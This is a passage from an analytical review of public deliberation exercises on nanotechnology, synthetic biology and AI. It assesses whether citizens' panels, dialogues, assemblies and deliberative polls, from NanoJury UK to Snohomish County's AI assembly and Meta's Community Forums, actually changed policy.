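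The panellists were not easily steered, however. Some looked up nanotechnology products and regulators themselves. One from Madison had accepted an expert's assurance that scientists were taking care of safety, but became much more cautious after reading about the risks online. Hamlett and colleagues count safety recommendations in five of the six final reports and environmental concerns in three, while Powell and colleagues say that every report dealt with environmental health and safety in some form.

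Conformity was less overt than Sunstein feared. Several Madison panellists said that they had kept strong opinions to themselves to avoid conflict, to save time or so as not to dominate. One had wanted to raise objections on the last day but did not, because there was no time left to convince anybody. These accounts are in tension with the organisers' evidence of real consensus. In the final survey, about 90 per cent agreed that their panel's report reflected their own preferences, and only 3 per cent objected to many of its main points. But people may honestly endorse a report while knowing that it leaves out something they cared about.

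Many panellists also saw themselves as research subjects. "We were more of an experiment than anything else", one said. This feeling, and the lack of any promise that officials would respond, discouraged some from arguing hard. The interviews have their own bias, since some interviewers had run the Madison meetings. Interviewees may have been polite about those meetings and harsher about the distant online organisers. The Madison panel was also the most educated, so its members may have been unusually ready to criticise, or unusually comfortable.

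### Is the discussion necessary?

Cobb ended by asking whether a cheaper method would have worked as well. PytlikZillig and Tomkins (2011) complained more broadly that social scientists had given organisers little systematic guidance on which engagement methods suit which purposes.

Researchers have since made some of the missing comparisons in studies of American college students who learned about nanotechnology over a semester. In three studies, some students discussed ethical scenarios in groups while others thought about them alone, and both ended up with similar attitudes. In another study, researchers found no overall difference in attitudes between students in like-minded groups and those in mixed groups, or between those with active and passive facilitators.

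In most of the studies, students became slightly more cautious, as the forum's panellists did on most applications. Much of the students' shift came before they received any detailed information, perhaps because the first survey prompted them to look the subject up. Students who read well-sourced, balanced material worried more about the risks than those who read weaker, more promotional material. There was little sign of polarisation, but on how strictly to regulate nanotechnology, students who were less open to new experience became more extreme in mixed groups, while more open students became more extreme among people who agreed with them.

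Students completing coursework differ greatly from a citizens' panel, and a class discussion is much shorter than two weekends. But these studies provide the randomised comparisons that the forum lacked, and they suggest that reading and reflection account for much of the change in people's attitudes. An organiser who only wants to know how informed people would answer a set of questions may not need to bring them together. However, a survey would not have turned up the Tempe panellist's question about medicinal plants, because nobody who wrote the questions had thought of it.

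## Whether the exercises changed policy

The Tempe panellist's question about medicinal plants would have been useful to a regulator only if the regulator had heard it and acted on it. Organisers often describe their exercises as influential, which can mean several things. In the most demanding sense, somebody makes a decision they would not otherwise have made, such as funding one kind of research instead of another. An institution may instead change a procedure, for example by adding a question to its grant application form, which may not alter any later decision. It may cite the exercise in a report or a speech, or it may do nothing. Citations are the easiest of these to count, but they reveal little about influence, because an official can cite a dialogue in support of an existing plan.

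In their 2007 review of six British nanotechnology projects, Gavelin and colleagues argued that most people define influence too narrowly. They thought early discussions were more likely to work indirectly, by changing the outlook of the scientists and officials who took part. In their best example, a member of the public asked a scientist whether she should use a sunscreen containing nanoparticles on her children. The scientists in the room could not answer because nobody knew, and the one she had asked later wrote a grant proposal to study how cells respond to nanoparticles.

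That is a real effect on research, and it would not have appeared in any list of recommendations. But it is only one case among eight scientists who volunteered for interviews. Reassurance was more common, with five saying that the public accepted science more readily than they had expected. Involve, the organisation behind the review, gives advice and training on public participation, so it also had an interest in defining success generously.

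One participant in the Nanodialogues suggested a standard that is easier to apply, saying it would count as a success if officials came back and explained that they had considered the recommendations and disagreed. Replying takes an institution very little effort. By the time of the review, four of the six projects had reported to the government or another institution, but only the east London inquiry had received a formal response.

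Even when a decision matches what a panel wanted, the panel may not have caused it. Scientists, companies and campaigners were usually advising the same institution at the same time, often with better access. Showing that the public made the difference would require knowing what the decision-makers intended beforehand, and institutions rarely publish that. Without that, the best evidence would be a case where lay people and experts disagreed and the institution sided with the lay people. Nobody has documented a clear example from nanotechnology or synthetic biology.

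### Why the first British projects had little effect

Gavelin and colleagues reviewed six projects, including NanoJury UK, the Nanodialogues, a series of talks and debates run by science communicators, and a discussion game. They found that members of the public expected policy-makers to use their findings, but there was little evidence that anyone had. Several of the officials and organisations meant to receive the findings were disappointed too, because they had wanted firmer evidence.

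Part of the trouble was that the main funder was the Office of Science and Innovation, but many recommendations concerned regulation, which was a matter for the environment ministry. That ministry had no part in planning the projects. The recommendations also tended not to be about the decision at hand. Of the twelve made by the east London residents, only three were about nanotechnology and the environment, and only one was specifically about cleaning up polluted land, the subject of their inquiry.

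A more basic problem was that there was often no decision to influence. One organiser told the reviewers that scientists and the public had agreed that no person or group was taking responsibility for nanotechnologies or making decisions about them. A panel that meets this early can say what it values, but no official is in charge of the choice and there is no deadline for making it, so the panel's views may be forgotten by the time a decision comes up.

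Gavelin and colleagues recommended that institutions reply formally within a reasonable time, explaining what they would and would not act on and why. They also wanted officials to attend the discussions instead of waiting for the report. Richard Jones, who chaired the group behind the review, was advising EPSRC on nanotechnology at the time. The council soon did something close to what the review recommended.

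### The nanomedicine funding call

EPSRC was starting a series of "Grand Challenges", large projects aimed at social needs, and wanted one on nanotechnology in medicine. The research councils expected to have around £30 million for it, according to Soft Machines' *What the public think about nanomedicine*. The field was too wide for that sum, so EPSRC had to choose one or two areas. A Strategic Advisory Team of about a dozen experts from universities and industry, some from abroad, would recommend which. EPSRC also consulted specialists, including at an open meeting for researchers and potential users of the research.

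All this was standard practice. EPSRC's Societal Issues Panel, a committee set up in 2006, added a new element by enthusiastically backing a public dialogue as part of the consultation. The council had therefore settled which decision the dialogue would inform, and who would make it, before anyone recruited participants. This is the clearest policy link in any of the nanotechnology exercises.

Workshop participants found good and bad points in all six uses they discussed, but *Connecting public dialogue with policy in nanomedicine* (Jones, 2008) reported a clear order of preference.

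| Use of nanotechnology | Public's view | In the funding call? |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing disease and diagnosing it early | First choice | Yes, as diagnosis |
| Delivering drugs to the right part of the body | Second choice | Yes |
| Controlling pathogens, for example with germ-killing surfaces | Lower priority | No |
| Materials that help the body regenerate | Lower priority | No |
| Developing new drugs | Lower priority | No |
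| Single devices that diagnose and treat automatically ("theranostics") | Strongest misgivings | No |

People gave consistent reasons. They liked early diagnosis because it would give them information they could use to change how they lived, and disliked theranostic devices because a machine would make choices for them. They also rejected excessive caution because the field might stagnate.

Early diagnosis and better-targeted drugs meet obvious medical needs, so a committee of specialists could easily have picked both without asking anyone, even though two topics drawn at random from the six would match the public's favourites only one time in fifteen. Jones calls the information from the dialogue "non-obvious" and very useful in setting priorities. His inside view of the process is valuable, but he also sat on the dialogue's steering committee and so was partly judging his own project. None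 of his accounts records what the experts favoured before they saw the public's ranking. If the advisers had written down a provisional choice first, anyone could have compared it with that ranking.

The best clue to whether public engagement changed policy is that the call left out theranostics. Jones describes theranostics as an example of scientists' visions being out of line with what the public wants from new technology, so lay people and at least some experts probably disagreed about it. But the call also left out three uses that had caused much less concern, so theranostics may have been omitted only because the list had to be short.

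The public's power was limited. Experts had drawn up the list of six, and experts made the final recommendation. The size of the budget was never in question, though the Times Higher Education headline "Nanotech research funding halted by a thumbs-down from the public" could have misled readers about this. Jones objected that the dialogue had found strong support for nanotechnology in medicine and had not changed the total budget. The magazine's editor defended the article because she thought it made clear that the decision concerned a single programme.

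Leaving the recommendation to the advisers answers one objection to these exercises. Jones notes on Soft Machines that some people think the science minister should answer to Parliament for the research budget, not to a few dozen people in a workshop. But this arrangement also means that outsiders can't tell how much weight the advisers gave to the public's view. The public had a real opportunity to change the decision, but the evidence does not show whether it did.

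Officials soon took the programme as a model. *Nanotechnologies* (2010), a summary of evidence on British research, cites the Grand Challenges as an example of how dialogue might steer research. It also describes progress in publicly funded research on the environmental, health and safety effects of nanotechnology as "patchy", partly because academics do not find some of the work challenging. Both the Halifax jurors and the east London residents had asked for this kind of research, but nobody had tied their advice to a budget.

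### How the synthetic biology dialogue worked

EPSRC's next large exercise, a public dialogue on synthetic biology, was not tied to a comparable decision. EPSRC ran it with the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC), Britain's main public funder of non-medical biology, which had been worried about synthetic biology since 2006. Regulators concluded at a meeting that existing rules on genetic modification would cover most developments, but not wholly new organisms. The dialogue cost £334,000, of which the government's Sciencewise programme paid £234,000, according to Participedia's *UK Public Dialogue on Synthetic Biology*.

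The contractor began by interviewing 41 scientists, regulators, campaigners and others with a professional interest. It then recruited 160 members of the public, 40 each in London, Newcastle, Edinburgh and Llandudno in north Wales, and divided them into sixteen groups of ten. The members of most groups had something in common. One type of group consisted of women under 35 from professional households, and another of men over 55 from poorer ones. London had a group of people with strong environmental views, and Edinburgh a group of environmental sceptics.

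Each group met three times. The first evening was about science and technology in general, and the organisers mentioned synthetic biology only at the end. The second meeting, a full day, covered how scientists work, who pays them and who regulates them. Actors played people with opposing views, and scientists showed short films they had made about their working lives. On the third day, participants discussed uses of synthetic biology in medicine, energy, food and pollution clean-up, though each city covered only three of the four. The organisers paid each person £220 for the three sessions. Attendance fell from 152 to 130, and in London only 24 of the 40 recruits came to the last session.

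BBSRC and EPSRC's *Summary* reports great enthusiasm for the technology's potential, but also fears about who would control it, who would benefit and how people might misuse it. Participants attached conditions to particular uses. They wanted companies to make biofuels from agricultural waste and not put more pressure on farmland. On food, they feared that large companies would patent the results and leave poor countries dependent on the West.

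Participants also had advice for the councils. They worried that rewarding technical excellence could push ethics aside, and they wanted better checks on grant applications and a chance to express their hopes and concerns early in the funding process. They did not trust scientists to regulate themselves, and they doubted that existing rules could deal with novel organisms, a gap the regulators had already found.

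The independent evaluators thought well of the workshops overall. However, Grant and Williams (2010), in *Synthetic biology dialogue Interim evaluation report*, found that the second day covered so much that people gave first reactions instead of exploring the issues. In every group they observed, energy dropped when the discussion turned to funding, while regulation came up repeatedly without prompting, in some groups at the very start of the day. Funding was the only subject on which the sponsoring councils could act directly, so they heard livelier and more developed views on regulation, which they did not control, than on their own grants.

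### What the research councils did with the results

The report came out in June 2010, and that November the chief executives of both councils replied in an open letter, promising a list of actions (BBSRC and EPSRC 2010). About three years later, the councils published an account of what they had done, *Synthetic Biology Dialogue*. Comparing the two documents shows which promises lasted.

| Promise in November 2010 | What the councils later reported |
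|---|---|
| Review how they monitor ethical and social issues | BBSRC applicants would consider these issues when applying for a grant, not later |
| Develop ethics training for researchers | A BBSRC course that uses the dialogue's five questions, and a joint course in preparation |
| Commission work on judging new technologies early | A study from 2011, after which EPSRC's governing body endorsed a strategy for "responsible innovation" |
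| Raise concerns about regulation with the government | A meeting at the business department and letters to and from the Chief Scientific Adviser |
| Explore public input into what applicants must show about the social context of their work | BBSRC looked into it and did not find it practical at the time |
| Look into more public input on research programmes, perhaps through citizens' panels before funding | A dialogue on bioenergy and another on a strategic priority, with no mention of a citizens' panel |

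The councils deserve credit for responding to the dialogue. In under five months, two chief executives made promises that could be checked, and they kept most of them, whereas the Halifax jurors never received even a letter. The best-documented effect is the new requirement for BBSRC applicants, which matters because the council was spending about £380 million a year. Participedia describes BBSRC's review of ethics in grants as a direct result of the dialogue.

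However, the changes mostly affected what scientists had to think about, and the promises to give the public a say in funding came to less. BBSRC abandoned the idea of having the public help design the new ethics requirements, and the citizens' panels, which the letter had offered only as an example, were not set up. This fits Claire Marris's complaint that institutions took the five questions as a request for scientists to prove their good intentions. A scientist on a training course can answer "What is the purpose?" to everyone's satisfaction without giving anyone outside the laboratory the power to reject the answer. The councils also published no figures on how many applications failed or changed because of the new requirement.

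The dialogue's influence on responsible innovation is harder to judge. Responsible innovation means considering the purposes and effects of research while it is under way, and adjusting the work in response. EPSRC and the social science research council paid Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten to develop a framework for it, beginning with a £60,000 study. Participedia presents this work as a continuation of the dialogue's themes. But Macnaghten had argued for much the same approach in the DEEPEN project on nanotechnology. The dialogue may have helped to persuade EPSRC, but the idea had other sources and would probably have reached the council anyway.

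The councils also credit the dialogue with shaping funding calls. The Joint Synthetic Biology Initiative, worth up to £2.4 million from four public bodies, asked applicants to detail how they would address social and ethical concerns, and the lead researchers on the winning projects attended a workshop on those concerns. In 2012 the government's innovation agency prepared a responsible innovation framework for a synthetic biology competition. These changes affected the terms of funding. The councils do not claim that the dialogue altered which uses of synthetic biology were funded, and in their account they do not mention the participants' condition about biofuels and farmland.

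Their claim about the national plan, the 2012 synthetic biology roadmap, is modest. They report that the dialogue influenced the broad membership of the panel that wrote the plan and the inclusion of topics such as governance, and that it appeared in the document as a case study. The plan's purpose was already fixed. IfM's *The future of synthetic biology in the UK*, from the Cambridge institute whose consultants worked on the roadmap, describes a government that hoped for a billion-pound industry and wanted an ethical framework that would "inspire public confidence". Social scientists on the panel later complained that the drafting had narrowed their own contributions, so the views of lay people outside the panel probably did little to redirect the plan.

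Most of this evidence comes from the councils' own account, in which they give examples of success and conclude that these show how influential the dialogue was. In a government blog article (*BBSRC*, 2014), Middleton, a member of the council's staff, calls that account the final element of the evaluation. This blurs the difference between evaluation and self-assessment, because the councils wrote the account themselves.

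The independent evaluators' interim report dates from July 2010, too early for the dialogue to have had any effect. For their final report, in April 2011, they interviewed people by telephone, surveyed 24 participants and mapped where others had cited the dialogue. According to Participedia's summary, they were still asking how the public would know that anyone had listened. BBSRC's new application procedure and EPSRC's strategy came later, and no outside evaluator appears to have checked what difference either made.

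The two British dialogues seem to have had different kinds of effects because only one was tied to a pending decision. The nanomedicine participants answered a question that a committee had to settle within months. The synthetic biology participants gave their views on a whole field to two councils whose chief executives had endorsed the exercise but had no specific decision for it to inform. Staff then fitted the findings into whatever they were already revising, so the main results were changes to training courses and application forms.

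### National debates without a decision

The American forum on human enhancement had no formal link to decision-makers, and no agency is known to have changed anything because of it. The Dutch and French governments each attempted a much larger debate, open to the whole country.

Critics had attacked the Dutch government for ignoring the results of a debate on nuclear energy in the 1980s, and for slanting an early 2000s debate on biotechnology and food in favour of GM food. For nanotechnology, officials decided not to interfere, and in 2009 they handed the debate to an independent committee of nine, whose reports the government would use in developing its policy. Krabbenborg's *A democratic inquiry launched and lost* describes what followed, drawing on interviews, policy papers and the committee's meetings.

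The committee invited proposals for activities and funded 35 of the roughly 120 it received. It planned to inform people first and then hold a debate, but informing people gradually became its main focus. It chose projects partly by how many people they would reach, and project leaders had to report their audience figures and media coverage every two months. Eighteen of the 35 projects produced materials such as brochures, television programmes and teaching packs, and most of these explained nanotechnology to a passive audience. In effect, the committee went back to the deficit model that dialogue was supposed to replace.

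Proposals from campaign groups fared badly. One environmental organisation, which thought policy-makers were neglecting the risks of nanoparticles in cosmetics, proposed that naked women wearing the products protest at the seat of parliament in The Hague. The committee, which "preferred reasoned discussions over heated debates", rejected the idea. The few other proposals from civil society groups failed in the first round, mainly because assessors thought they were one-sided. The committee then advised the groups on how to write a balanced proposal. A public body has good reason not to pay for a stunt, but requiring every campaigner to present both sides removes much of the reason to invite campaigners.

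The committee's chair wanted to keep the government and industry at a distance, and said that no one should hold the steering wheel "except society itself". This protected the debate from the charge of bias that had damaged its predecessor. It also meant that scientists and companies were seldom there to answer questions, and that nobody with power over research felt responsible for the outcome. Krabbenborg concludes that the issues people raised were never connected to decisions in research and policy institutions. Krabbenborg led one of the funded projects, and so had both a close view and a stake in the matter. But the finding is plausible because the design offered few ways to make that connection.

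Krabbenborg describes how Pièces et Main d'Oeuvre, a group of citizens who objected to the close ties between research, industry and politicians, refused to take part officially in France's national debate of 2009–10. The group displayed banners, held its own meetings alongside the official ones and published advice on how to contest the debate. The government had hoped for calm discussion, but opponents disrupted the official programme in protest against the debate itself. Wynne's distinction between invited and uninvited participation fits the case well, since the protesters took the invitation as evidence that the state had already decided to go ahead.

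The French environmental law of August 2009 that called for the debate had already set compulsory declaration of nanoparticles as a goal. The rule requiring companies to declare the nanoparticles they make, import or sell took effect in 2013. The debate may have kept up the pressure to carry out that goal, but comparing French policy before and after the debate would give it too much credit, because the idea came first.

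### Later work on synthetic biology

Later European engagement was less closely tied to particular decisions. SYNENERGENE, a project funded by the European Commission, ran from July 2013 to June 2017 and brought together researchers, officials, other interested parties and the public, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*. Its formal purpose was "mobilisation" and "mutual learning", so it could achieve its aims without any institution changing what it did.

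In October 2025, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) adopted its first policy on synthetic biology by a vote of its members, which are governments and organisations rather than lay people chosen to resemble a population. In Britain, where officials now tend to call the field engineering biology, Milne, in *engineering biology and public navigating engagement and trust*, found little recent research on public views. Milne quotes a House of Lords report warning that failure to engage with the public "could jeopardise some applications". EPSRC had given much the same reason for engaging the public in 2009.

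The table sets out the main exercises by the decision at stake, the commitment made beforehand, and the effect that anyone has documented.

| Exercise | Decision at stake | Prior commitment | Documented effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoJury UK, 2005 | None in particular | None, though an official promised a response at the launch | None, and no reply |
| Nanodialogues, east London, 2006 | Whether to authorise nanoparticles for cleaning polluted ground | The Environment Agency took part as a partner | A written reply, and rules that mostly matched advice experts had already given |
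| US National Citizens' Technology Forum, 2008 | None | None | None known |
| EPSRC nanomedicine dialogue, 2008 | Which one or two areas a call of about £30 million would cover | The council made the dialogue one of several inputs | The call covered the public's top two choices, but the experts' earlier preferences are unknown |
| UK Synthetic Biology Dialogue, 2009–10 | None in particular | General endorsement by both chief executives | A written reply, earlier ethical questions for BBSRC applicants, and training; a less certain part in responsible innovation and the roadmap |
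| Dutch societal dialogue, from 2009 | General nanotechnology policy | The government would use the committee's reports | No clear link to any decision |
| French national debate, 2009–10 | General nanotechnology policy | A law called for the debate | None clearly due to the debate, since the same law had already set the goal of compulsory declaration |

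## What public deliberation on AI has done so far

Most members of the nanotechnology panels first encountered the subject there, but people who join a panel on AI have usually used it already. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire before a citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, about 87 per cent had used at least one AI tool, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). Their opinions are therefore based on some experience, at least of chatbots and translation software.

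Most exercises completed by late 2026 were about how governments and the public should use AI, or how companies should design particular products. No known mini-public has focused on catastrophic risk, the chance that advanced AI helps cause mass deaths or escapes human control.

Two earlier panels also took a broad view of AI. In 2023 eleven members of the British public formed the People's Panel on AI, followed the events around the government's AI Safety Summit and wrote recommendations. In early 2024 Belgium, which then held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, brought together 60 randomly selected people to discuss what Europe should do about AI.

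### A county and its own software

In 2025 two public broadcasters in Washington State, KNKX and Cascade PBS, used public records to show that city officials had used ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. Nate Nehring, a councillor in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, read the stories and sponsored a resolution supporting a civic assembly (the American term for a citizens' assembly) on how the county government should use AI, if at all. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed.

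The organisers of the Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI wrote to thousands of residents and chose members from those who replied, so that the group resembled the county. They paid each member $500 and provided childcare. According to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, 40 people began work on the weekend of 2 May 2026, but KNKX reports 29. Some members most likely dropped out, although New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* gives the number as 40 for all three weekends.

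Civic Genius, a nonprofit, ran the sessions. Members heard from law and technology professors, AI company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway. They also saw a list of the AI tools the county already used, which included Microsoft Copilot, cameras that read number plates, and a program that suggests questions to emergency call handlers. One member asked why they were there if the county was already using these tools. Evaluators had made a similar point about the east London inquiry into nanoparticles, which also came after others had made most of the early choices. Lateness matters less here, though, because a county can stop using a program fairly easily.

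On the second weekend, members acted out imagined scenes. In one, a caller having a heart attack struggled with an AI operator that did not recognise the urgency. In reality, humans answer Snohomish's emergency calls. The scene may have put people off automated calls, much as the magnetic cage in the 2008 American forum may have put panellists off brain chips. But one member, Hillary Moralez, thought nearly everybody disliked automated calls anyway.

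Members then wrote proposals and voted on them anonymously by phone, with 80 per cent support needed to pass. They approved 35. Among other things, these asked the county to:

- tell residents when staff use AI to answer their emails, and when they are dealing with an AI system
- make sure that humans always take the final decision
- give residents legal recourse if their data leaks
- set up an oversight board of independent experts, residents and county employees, which would classify each system by risk and plan how to audit it.

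A proposal that the county should use AI as a tool for employees, not to replace a whole department or type of job, won 79 per cent of the vote, just short of the 80 per cent it needed. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 people, and one more vote would have carried it. The final report still lists proposals that got between 50 and 80 per cent as having "broad support". This deals with a problem that consensus conferences never solved, because readers can see what most members wanted as well as what nearly all of them could accept.

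Jessica Rhodes, who works in an elementary school, said facilitators were dismissive when members raised the environmental effects of data centres, and kept steering them back to the subject. In 2008, moderators of a nanotechnology panel had done the same to panellists who asked about factory waste. Rhodes and a few others wrote their own list of environmental recommendations, and after some back-and-forth the facilitators added it to the report as an appendix. Jillian Youngblood, the director of Civic Genius, said they had to focus on what the county controls directly.

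Members also asked why no county employees spoke to them. The county executive had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, although Nehring had suggested sending people from the IT department. The committee in charge of the Dutch nanotechnology debate kept officials at a distance for the same reason. In both cases, the public lost the chance to question the people who would have to carry out its advice. For example, the assembly argued over whether an error rate above 15 or 5 per cent should force the county to drop a system, and members needed to know whether anybody in the county measures errors.

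The council had promised more than most sponsors of nanotechnology exercises. HeraldNet's editorial *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* said there would be public hearings, after which the council would say which proposals it would carry out, which it would not, and why. It also said that a body with expertise in civic assemblies would independently evaluate the process. Cascade PBS's *The Newsfeed* (2026) goes further, reporting that the council would try to adopt the recommendations into law.

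Members were due to present their report on 8 July 2026. The council's next known response appears in the headline of Richmond (2026), *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*. In November, Nehring and Jared Mead, who had co-sponsored the resolution, were listed to speak at a New America event on the lessons of the assembly. The 35 recommendations have not become county policy, and there is no record of the council passing a law based on them or replying to them one by one. It is too early to call this a failure, because the British research councils took almost five months to answer the synthetic biology dialogue and Snohomish has had its report for about as long.

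The council did approve an emergency pause of at least six months on data centre development while it wrote permanent policies (Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*). Rhodes and her allies presumably welcomed this. But the vote came about two weeks before the assembly was due to report, and nothing suggests that the assembly prompted it.

### A university and AI in general

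The Swiss assembly covered a broader subject and was not meant to inform a decision. The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva and funded it jointly with the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz. Demoscan, an association that specialises in such events, designed the process.

The organisers recruited carefully. They wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, of whom 734 answered the questionnaire and 177 said they could attend for four days. A weighted random draw then picked 40. University graduates made up 49 per cent of the volunteers but 37.5 per cent of the final group, so the draw corrected for graduates' greater willingness to take part. People on the right were scarcer among the volunteers than among all respondents, but the final group still included some. This was much better than the American forum of 2008, which recruited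 few Republicans. However, nine out of ten people never answered the letter, which remains a weakness, and the technical subject may have put some of them off.

Members had a lot of freedom over the agenda. They named eight clusters of issues by the end of the first weekend and cut them to five on the third day: the role of the state, access and education, work, telling human creations from AI output, and responsible practices. On the fourth day they wrote 20 proposals, some for society at large and some for policymakers. They wanted a federal office for AI, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, the right for authors to keep their work away from AI, and a task force on cybercrime.

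The members also proposed lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example of a recipient. Marcel Salathé, an EPFL professor, had introduced AI to them on the first day and spoke again on the second. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and there is no reason to think Salathé was unfair. The members may also have wanted to fund universities before they arrived, since 57 per cent of survey respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, the highest share for any institution, compared with 10 per cent for technology companies. Even so, a critic like Singh would notice that EPFL hosted the event and could benefit from its advice.

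In spring 2026, the University of Edinburgh ran a one-day event in Scotland for 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civil society and the wider public. The resulting report calls for long-term funding for the national supercomputer, which the university hosts, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. It also recommends that Britain set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI. Most participants attended as interested parties, so the event was not a mini-public and its report can't be taken as the view of ordinary Scots.

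Members of the Swiss assembly viewed AI more favourably, on average, by the end. The change was statistically significant, but it was measured in an exit survey of 39 people, and the organisers mention no comparison group. The American nanotechnology panellists became warier of most applications over their month of discussion. The two results don't really conflict, because the Swiss members gave an overall impression of something most of them probably used, while the Americans judged brain implants and drugs for prisoners.

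No ministry or parliament had committed to answering the assembly's 20 proposals. Two members of the national parliament spoke to the assembly on its first day, but the organisers promised only to publicise the results and explore how they might inform later debates. The assembly's members hoped in their preamble that the proposals would be "well received", but no government response is known.

### Polls on public services and the law

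Most other deliberation on AI has been in deliberative polls, which Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs under James Fishkin. Many now take place online in small video discussions without a human moderator, on a platform that queues speakers, prompts quiet people to speak and moves the group through an agenda. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) lists 54 events held on the platform up to December 2025 with at least 100 participants, 11 of which name AI in their topic. A typical participant spent between two and five hours in discussion at each of the 11, compared with four full days in Lausanne.

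Few of these concerned public services. In March 2024, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs consulted 468 people on using AI to protect the integrity of information. In December 2025, 226 Brazilians discussed how public legal aid should buy and govern AI. Like the questions that worked best in nanomedicine, this one was narrow and tied to a decision somebody has to make, in this case which software a legal aid office buys. Gelauff and colleagues looked for a published account of the event but found none, so its results and any effects are unknown.

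*A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes another poll by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, this one on state law, in the autumn of 2025. The lab asked 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado about the proposals in Colorado's consumer AI act, which covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions but not chatbots. Using an actual law gave people something definite to judge. But the lab commissioned the poll itself, and there is no sign that Colorado's legislators had promised to consider the outcome. One indirect route to lawmakers was a symposium on public attitudes to AI that the lab co-hosted that December. According to the Hoover Institution, two members of Congress were among the fifty people who came.

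### Companies asking about their own products

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has sponsored more deliberation on AI than any government. It calls its deliberative polls Community Forums, and Stanford's lab runs them and publishes the results.

| Date | Subject | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | How chatbots should behave | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States |
| October 2024 | How forward AI agents should be with their users | Nearly 900 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey |
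| November 2025 | AI agents, with five other companies | 503 in India and the United States |
| November 2025 | Glasses and other wearable devices with AI | 580 in India and the United States |

AI agents are systems that plan and act on a user's behalf, for example by making a purchase. Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for the forum on agents in 2025. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), participants were happy for agents to do repetitive or low-risk jobs. They were cautious about medical and financial jobs, but more open to these if the user had to approve the final step. Like the Snohomish members, they also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

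The forum on wearables has the most detailed results. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports the answers 319 Americans gave before and after they deliberated.

| Statement about AI glasses | Support, before → after | Oppose, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| They should always process my surroundings and decide for themselves when to capture something | 18.2% → 16.0% | 54.7% → 72.7% |
| They should work out what to capture but ask me first | 41.3% → 46.0% | 29.4% → 32.9% |
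| They should capture only when I tell them to | 72.5% → 85.5% | 8.5% → 3.4% |
| Workplaces and schools should set the rules for their use there | 62.7% → 80.4% | 20.6% → 8.5% |
| There should be no rules for their use in public | 35.8% → 24.3% | 47.9% → 64.5% |

Much of the change on the first three statements came from people who had started with no opinion, as in the nanotechnology forum. Opposition to always-on glasses rose by 18 points, while the share of undecided people fell by more than half that amount. On the last statement, however, support for having no rules in public fell by more than 11 points, so a fair number of people must have changed their minds.

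Afterwards 68 per cent also agreed that people should decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public, in line with social norms. So at least 32 per cent of the group must have wanted people to decide for themselves but rejected having no rules. That position is sensible enough, since most people treat mobile phones in much the same way, but a company could quote only the first answer and a regulator only the second.

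Stanford's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports that Indian participants leaned slightly towards letting governments set the rules in public places, while Americans preferred to leave it to individuals. In the Santa Barbara and Cardiff workshops, by contrast, country made little difference, though the United States and India differ much more than the United States and Britain do.

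The lab had a control group, which the 2008 forum lacked. However, the American report compares this group with the participants only at the start, when the two held similar views on nearly everything. The report does not show how the control group's answers changed, so readers cannot subtract that change from the participants' shift. A Norwegian poll on AI in the public sector, which Arnesen and colleagues published in 2024, used a neater design. As Gelauff and colleagues explain, the researchers compared two groups that deliberated on different topics, so a difference between them could not come from the kind of person who volunteers for such events.

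Participants also learned mostly definitions. The share who could pick the right description of "frontier AI", the most advanced systems, rose from 51 to 79 per cent, while the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12 to 13 per cent. The five hours of briefing and discussion about glasses may not have covered this, but people who don't know what data a company uses are badly placed to judge what it should be allowed to record.

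Participants as a group usually left Meta's forums more positive about AI. The lab compared ten national samples from 2023 to 2025, and the share who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives rose in all ten, by between 1 and 12 points. In the 2025 American sample it rose from 38 to 47 per cent. Such a rise could be useful to a sponsor that wants acceptance, whether or not its products change. But it was smaller than the change outside the forums, where the share of Americans who held this view before deliberating fell from 50 per cent in 2023 to 38 per cent in 2025. Also, 20 per cent of the 2025 American participants thought the platform sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions.

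Meta's choice of questions probably mattered more than the platform did. Participants could say when the glasses should record and who should control them, but none of the published proposals addressed whether Meta should sell glasses that can watch everything.

### Open calls for comment

Governments have mostly consulted the public on AI the older way, by publishing a document and inviting anyone to respond. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three such calls.

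| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How to support responsible AI | A roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI | Whether developers should release the weights of powerful models |
| Responses | 510 | 73 | 326 |
| From individuals | 36% of the published ones | 1% | 74% |
| Next largest group, or largest in Colombia | Firms, 24% | Academics, 58% | Firms, 9% |

(Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.) The figure for individuals in Colombia is low partly because the form asked people about themselves and their sector, which made it hard to tell who was writing for an organisation.

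Aaronson and Moreno found that none of the governments advertised its call for comments widely or did enough to prepare people to answer. They concluded that officials in all three countries were "unwilling and unable to create a feedback loop", and that what citizens said did not make it into policy. Their complaint that less than 1 per cent of each population responded is less convincing, because 1 per cent of Americans is more than three million people, and no official could read that many comments. A few hundred responses would be enough if they came from a cross-section of the country, but these did not.

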